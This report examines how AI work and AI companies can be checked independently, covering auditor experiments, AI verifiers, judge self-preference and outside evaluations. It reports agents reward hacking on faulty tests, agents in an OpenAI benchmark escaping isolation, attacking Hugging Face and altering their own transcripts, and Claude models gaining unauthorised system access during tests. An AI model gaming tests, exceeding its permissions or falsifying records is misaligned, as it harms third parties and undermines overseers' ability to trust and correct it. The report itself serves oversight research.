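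### What separates the useful checks from the useless ones

A checker who profits from a false answer can be worse than no checker. The evidence is clearest on the effect of shared gain, because Weisel and Shalvi changed only the players' pay in their game.

The Gujarat experiment was a large randomised test, in a real market, of changing who chooses and pays the checker. Because the package it tested also included repeat readings and a higher fee, it does not show that a central fund alone will make auditors honest.

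The evidence for hiding the first answer from the second checker is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. In theory, hiding it should help, because a checker who starts from someone else's answer is likely to miss the same faults. But nurses in Sydney so rarely checked independently that researchers could not measure the benefit. In the die game, B always saw A's number, so the game did not test hiding it. Hiding the number would presumably have made matching harder, though two players could still have settled on always reporting a six.

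Unlike the wards and the die game, Gujarat also had a second set of measurements that could expose a checker's wrong readings. Auditors there knew that one reading in five would be repeated. On the wards, by contrast, a nurse who glances at a syringe and signs leaves the same record as one who recalculates the dose.

### How far this carries over to AI audits

Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest they studied exists in every market for outside audits, but caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. In AI audits, two experts may honestly disagree about whether a medical summary is misleading, whereas two laboratories can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A repeat test would therefore work best on the parts of an AI audit with clear answers, such as the share of invented letters in which the model got a dose wrong. The second tester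 would also need the same version of the model, since a change in the meantime could make an honest first report look false.

Random assignment suits a market with many similar clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, most of them textile factories. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would save effort, but the bribery game suggests they would also give the two sides more time to become comfortable with each other.

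The hospital results probably apply better to routine approvals inside a company than to a yearly audit. A founder who approves several software changes a day, each summarized by the other founder, is in much the same position as a nurse who is told what is in the syringe. The nurses were trained professionals with patients in front of them, so it would be optimistic to expect busy founders to do better just because a policy requires it. The optional checks in Sydney are weak evidence that founders might pay more attention if they received fewer requests, only for changes that somebody is unsure about. But a dishonest founder would never ask for an optional check, so changes that could do serious harm should still require a second approval.

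The die game is the furthest from real audits. Its players risked no licence, lawsuit or reputation, and they knew nobody could see their dice. They also had no duty to check each other, so the game shows how pairs collude but not how well a checker detects errors. The size of the effect is weak evidence of how often two company founders would lie. The founders' incentives are similar to the players', though, because both founders earn money if the clinic believes their test results and neither does if one objects.

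The clinic could borrow most of the Gujarat package on a small scale. It could choose the evaluator itself and have the founders pay a fixed fee in advance, high enough to cover the work. It could also ask a second expert to score a random fifth of the answers without seeing the evaluator's marks, and tell the evaluator about this check beforehand. Nobody has shown that this would work as well for medical summaries as it did for wastewater, and a small clinic may struggle to find even one suitable expert.

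## Experiments with AI systems that check AI work

If the clinic can't find a human expert, one AI system could check another's work. Experiments can show whether the second system notices faults the first one missed, but not whether it counts as a second party, because that depends on who controls it. Most of these experiments concern computer code, where running the program usually shows which system was right.

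### A builder's tests and a fresh verifier's

The experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) comes closest to the founders' situation. Sion and April gave a builder agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, written specifications for three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. The agent wrote each program and its own tests. A separate session of the same model, which saw none of the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote tests as a verifier. In the fullest version of the experiment, the verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more.

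To compare the tests, Sion and April used 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one small planted mistake. A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty version, not counting tests that also failed on a correct version. Sion and April wrote the documents service and its 14 faults themselves, and had two unrelated AI models write the other services and their 32 faults. They ran everything five times, which gave 15 programs and 230 chances to detect a fault.

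| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected (average of three services) | Faults detected after rescoring (of 230) | Correct programs blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 196 | 0 |
| Fresh verifier, specification only | 90.6% | 216 | 13 |
| Fresh verifier, specification and program together | 93.7% | 219 | 11 |
| Fresh verifier, specification first, then program | 95.4% | 221 | 14 |
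| The same two stages, verifier from another provider | 85.1% | 200 | 4 |

Sion and April registered their main comparison in advance, pitting the builder against the two-stage verifier. The verifier did better on 11 faults and the builder on 1, and they tied on the other 34 (*p* = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). Seven of the 11 were in the booking service. On equipment loans, both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

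The builder typically missed faults in rules that it had programmed correctly but had not tested. For example, the documents service uses a label to stop a repeated request from charging a customer twice, and that label must be tied to the user, not to a single login session. The builder's tests never caught the two faults of this kind, while the verifier's tests caught them 6 times out of 10.

Starting from the specification also exposed gaps in it. In 91.1% of these runs, verifiers raised at least one question about something it left open. For the founders, one such question might be whether a summary should list drugs a patient has stopped taking. The clinic could answer it before anyone tests the model.

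### Correct programs, wrongly blocked

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the verifier had no real faults to find. Its tests gave better protection against future faulty changes, but the experiment can't show how often they would stop a bad release.

Sion and April simulated a release gate that blocks a program if any test fails. The gate blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs when it used the two-stage verifier's tests, and none of them when it used the builder's own tests.

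Many of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' test software. Some tests needed inputs that the software didn't supply, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference version. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. A builder exposed the defect when it received the failures and, instead of changing its program, replied that the tests themselves had crashed.

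Sion and April then rescored the same tests with the missing inputs supplied. The comparison with the builder became slightly stronger, at 11 faults to 0. The number of wrongly blocked programs fell from 42 to 20 across the four kinds of verifier, so the defect had caused just over half of the blocks. But the two-stage verifier still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even though only 0.7% of its tests were wrong, because one wrong test is enough to block a correct program. If each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, a set of 60 has a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

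Somebody noticed this defect, which made good programs look bad, but a defect that hid faults by recording crashed tests as passes might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anyone relying on an AI verifier should therefore check the software that runs its tests, for instance by trying it on one program known to be correct and another with a known fault. Sion and April also recommend that the software reject any test it can't run instead of reporting a failure.

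### A fresh context or a different provider?

When GPT-5.5 replaced Claude as the two-stage verifier, it detected 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the builder. Claude did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none. Sion and April conclude that a fresh context improved the evidence more than a different model did.

That conclusion needs qualifying because the experiment compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this job, as Sion and April acknowledge. It also used about 70,000 tokens per program, compared with 126,000 for Claude's verifier. The benefit of a fresh context is also uncertain, because the builder never got a comparable budget to write more tests in its original conversation. Some of the verifier's advantage may have come from the extra work.

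*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Korean-language code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude, and ran 900 review sessions. On a 100-point scale that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

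The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The data also have problems. Song excluded one set of self-reviews because Song could not confirm that it was unedited model output. The 42.7% and 56.7% figures come from one of the more favourable combinations of runs. In one of those runs, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the scoring software looked for Korean keywords, so the software may have undercounted what Claude found.

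Song's errors were also planted in separate sessions, so Claude wasn't reviewing mistakes it had made while writing. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines whether models rate an action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation. If they do, a fresh context should help most with a model's own mistakes, but Song's experiment couldn't test this.

Capability probably matters more than either factor. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers of their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the draft, without being able to run it, and then submitted the final version. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the pass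 rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, as 13 problems went from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. Claude's review of its own drafts left their pass rate at 91.4%. Claude working alone did slightly better than the best mixed pair, at about half the cost.

Sion and April's verifier could report faults but not fix them, because a reviewer that rewrites the work becomes its second author, and nobody has checked the new version.

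### Real mistakes are harder to spot

Testing AI checkers on planted faults may make them look better than they are. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, collected real faults by giving coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. They kept programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests based on the original human developers' work. They paired each with a correct program the same model had written for the same request, and asked ten recent models to judge both.

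The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty programs, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. An agent had already overlooked all these faults, which probably made them harder to find than planted mistakes. Sion and April's 95.4% is therefore a poor guide to how many real faults a verifier would catch.

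Cuadron and Gupta also tested what a reliable outside check could add. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the average share of chains that ended with a fully working program from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some features that had worked. The clinic could send this message without understanding the program, as long as it had a dependable way to tell that something was wrong.

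### Do models favour their own work?

A model that judges answers may favour the ones it wrote. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. For failed tests, they measured how much more often a judge wrongly marked the test as passed when it had written the program itself.

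GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own programs as about those of unrelated models. The mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were right, but they were concentrated where a self-assessment would be most misleading. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for two of the twelve judges. On a second benchmark, which tested whether models followed instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically clear for only two judges. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias on that benchmark but didn't remove it.

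Some of what looks like self-preference is probably uncertainty. A model that answers a question wrongly is likely to struggle to judge other answers to it too. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies with a control that replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer, to see whether the judge still chose it. For example, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time on a reading test, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier studies, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

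These findings can be reconciled. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models that chose between two answers. Pombal and colleagues tested newer models that gave separate verdicts, and report that the bias remained after they controlled for difficulty and judge quality. Some models seem to have a real bias, but earlier work exaggerated it. The evidence on remedies is also mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends larger judges and step-by-step reasoning, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that such reasoning helps once they accounted for uncertainty.

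The bias could affect medical software. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, though they had to use a majority vote of AI models as the reference. The founders should at least not use their model, or a closely related one, to grade the model's summaries.

### Different companies, same mistakes

An AI judge can approve a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake, even if it doesn't favour its own work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

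Shared errors make panels of judges much less informative than their size suggests. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives

**effective number of independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation among the models was 0.391, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

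Other subjects show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

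Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation but may not prevent many shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The chance of a joint mistake also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a less accurate checker from another family can cancel out the benefit of its independence.

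In most of these studies, models gave an opinion. A verifier that writes and runs a test has an advantage because the program passes or fails regardless of what the verifier predicted. But shared errors can still affect which tests it writes and which results it counts as correct.

### Agents that see each other's work

Even agents that start out separate may not stay independent once they share records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions required agents to report a faulty test and forbade writing code just to pass it, which Vaid counted as cheating.

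When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this didn't fully stop the cheating. The other cheats stayed in the record with a "rejected" label, where the team could still copy them, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

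The timing of the warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned about a cheat that nobody had yet labelled, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted. A verifier's objections are therefore likely to be more useful before an approval than after it.

Vaid's results also support using a fresh context. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

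The effect wasn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents tested were doing the work rather than approving it, so the experiments are indirect evidence that an AI approver could become more lenient after seeing what others had accepted. They are also a reason to have the approver reach its verdict before it sees the others' verdicts.

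### Whether an AI agent can be the second approver

Suppose one founder uses an agent to build a new version of the model's software and a second agent, with its own name and signing key, to approve the release. The founder writes the instructions for both agents, starts them and can stop either one. If the second agent refuses, the founder can change its instructions and run it again until it agrees. The log will contain two valid signatures, but there is still only one key holder because the founder controls both agents. Better models wouldn't change this, since the founder could still delete the second agent's report.

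Sion and April address part of the problem by adapting the IEEE's dimensions of independence to AI agents. The verifier should not share the builder's context, the software that runs the builder should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's goal should not depend on the builder's success. Their experiment tested only differences in context and model, because their own software ran both agents. Their rules limit what the builder can do to the verifier, but not what a person who owns both can do. In their framework, the verifier only supplies evidence, and a human makes the final decision to release.

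An AI system can do more for the clinic if the clinic runs it. The clinic could agree on the specification with the founders, run the verifier from its own account, and keep the tests private. It would send the founders only the cases that failed, so that they couldn't build their software around the tests. The clinic would then be the separate evaluator, using the AI system as a tool.

The clinic could also hold one of the release keys and use it only after reading the verifier's report. Some of the verifier's objections will probably be wrong, so someone at the clinic would need to be able to tell a faulty test from a faulty product. If nobody can, the clinic will either block good releases or get used to overruling the verifier, and a founder could push through a bad release just by persuading the clinic that the objection was another false alarm.

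## Outside evaluators at work in frontier AI companies

The clinic may not find anyone who can tell a faulty test from a faulty product. Frontier AI companies are better placed because several specialist organisations already examine their models. But the companies usually decide what these evaluators can see, and often have a say in what the evaluators publish.

### From release tests to incident investigations

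The most familiar form of outside evaluation is testing before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests included checks of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or help with cyberattacks. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its results page, *Scheming research*, lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability while the company still has time to act, but they don't show whether the company will do so.

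Evaluators can also check a company's methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had set a narrow scope, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

A second form is a review of the company's own risk report, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on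 non-public evidence, so readers could see where they had to trust METR. This kind of review can expose a weak argument, but it starts from the company's own account of the risk.

An audit of the whole organisation would also cover models the public never sees and how the company makes decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that did part of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The pilot covered only the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR has been cautious about the word "audit", and explained in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

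In summer 2026, The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review those investigations.

### What different kinds of access can show

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. Their paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

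With **black-box access**, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers. If they obtain working attack code, they have shown that the model can write it, but failing to obtain it shows much less, because a more skilful request might have succeeded.

**Grey-box access** gives evaluators a partial view inside the model. They might see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, or train it further on their own examples. This helps them find abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal.

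Evaluators with white-box access can examine a model's weights, training data and design documents. Hurel and colleagues think this probably allows the most accurate risk assessment.

Even complete access to one model may give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might examine a well-behaved public model while a riskier version runs inside the company, or approve safety filters that the company later relaxes. Two parts of a system may each be safe alone but dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but leave its model weights poorly secured.

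### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose grading the whole audit on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
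| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
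| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, auditors can find carelessness, and at AAL-2 they can catch a company that reports only its best test results, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is for situations where the reader expects the company to cheat, such as a treaty between rival countries.

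In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and its levels are a proposal, not an established standard. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business if companies adopted the levels. Still, the levels make it harder for a company to present three weeks of testing as proof that it is safe.

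### Keeping the auditors independent

The proposal also sets rules for auditors that become stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any shares they hold. Staff who move between the company and the audit firm should wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and their pay should never depend on the result. At AAL-3, someone other than the company should pay them.

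Some of these rules are difficult to apply in such a small field. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees may threaten the firm's independence. There are so few frontier AI companies that Brundage and colleagues think the limit might need to be higher. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

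Other safeguards cover the audit itself. The auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The company should not read, keep or train on the auditors' private test questions without permission. It should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but not influence the conclusions. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

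### Six days at OpenAI

A 2026 investigation shows how far current practice is from this. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

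Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The terms were as follows:

- **Time:** six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits.
- **Period covered:** 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.
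- **Questions:** seven, agreed in advance. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.
- **Payment:** no fee, but free credits for using OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.
- **Publication:** the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

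The agreement excluded several questions that an outsider might consider more important. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that the agents' compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the agreement did not cover that later period.

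On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps and asked for better data, so OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

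To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because of gaps in the transcripts they could see only just over 90% of it. The comparison was useful, but OpenAI had supplied both records. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts, which shows why someone outside the system being judged needs to keep the records.

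The investigators could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done but not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

The investigation does not clearly match any one assurance level. It lasted six days, shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, but it involved detailed information about incidents, the kind of evidence Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2.

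### The model that read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so METR relied mainly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. The same model also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and the investigators could check only some by hand. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they expect other errors remain.

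The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators therefore warn that their account may be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

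They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have caught one. Even so, they say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

The investigation's main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from OpenAI, the company under investigation, which seriously weakens the investigation's technical independence. The findings about what the agents did are probably more reliable than those about their motives, because the investigators could trace many messages to the agents that sent them. A model from another company might not have shared GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises would have avoided that problem, though the model might have been less capable.

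### Can an invited investigator be independent?

Critics of these terms argue that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the period, must approve the questions, supplies the evidence and can redact the report. OpenAI can also decide whether to invite the investigators back, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it even if nobody threatens them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case about METR's work with Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules that accountants follow.

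The investigators reply that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened. OpenAI's staff answered questions during an unusually busy time, and the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR also disclosed the limits of the arrangement. It states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases.

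They also explain in a footnote that they felt pressure because METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This pressure influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust the findings, but it doesn't remove the pressure. The investigation established more than OpenAI could have alone, because outsiders read the raw evidence and exposed gaps in it. The investigation is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, most of which its terms excluded.

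Changing who pays, as the Gujarat experiment did, would solve only part of the problem. METR took no fee, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, read the transcripts and return for the next investigation.

### Evaluators who stay longer

Some companies have since promised outsiders more lasting access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate.

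OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because each covers only selected work. METR can set its own priorities, but within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and on terms agreed with the company. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it produces.) Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work.

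Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Readers would then at least know that something is missing, as they would from the clinic's record of an unanswered challenge. How well this works will depend on whether Apollo is willing to disclose a refusal while its team is still inside the company.

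### When access becomes a security risk

Each new evaluator also gives thieves another organisation to attack. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to map the dangers. They identify seven:

- theft of the model;
- theft of enough knowledge to build a similar one;
- tampering with the model;
- ways around its safety controls;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
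- stolen passwords or other credentials;
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended.

The dangers of giving someone access to a model depend on the kind of access. Permission to change the model's internal workings is rated the highest risk overall, because an intruder could use it to plant a hidden fault. Permission only to read them is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Sending ordinary requests is rated among the safest forms of access, although an attacker can still use it to look for ways around the safety controls or to train an imitation of the model.

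The ratings are the experts' judgements, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google supported the work, and AI companies have an interest in emphasising the risks of access. But there are real precedents, such as when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023 and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues recommend sealed computing environments for work on weights, physical security keys, and credentials that expire automatically. They assign the technical measures to the developer and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides. Working on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, also keeps sensitive files in the building, but it can give the company more control over what evaluators see and more opportunity to watch them work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that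 also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests.

METR's experience shows that an evaluator can be a target. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its safeguards for confidential information, which included security tests and audits at least once a year. The following month, an attacker stole one of its keys for using public AI models. According to the account METR (2026) published in August, a researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, where a software fault silently disabled the login. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that METR had received from an AI company. METR did not notice at first because its usage was normally heavy, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

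The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, which kept the damage from being worse. In this case, dividing access among staff limited what a thief could reach.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished evaluation results, including some output from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or reached any non-public data. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems.

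Another risk, which Hurel and colleagues mention but largely leave aside, is that the model itself may cause harm during a test. Evaluators often need a version with its safeguards turned off to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet through an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in that environment. OpenAI (2026) also reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests, calls in *Addressing Recent Incidents* for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release testing.

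The two founders would face a smaller version of these choices if they hired an evaluator. They could give the evaluator a login that expires when the test ends and works only on a separate copy of their system, loaded with invented letters. This would prevent the evaluator from seeing patients' records, but also from checking how the model handles real letters.

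## How laws define an independent AI auditor

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders to admit and on what terms. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year, but each developer will still choose and pay its auditor. Lawmakers elsewhere in the United States and in Europe have mostly left companies the same freedom.

### Who must have an audit

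Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit duty applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The two founders fall far below both thresholds.

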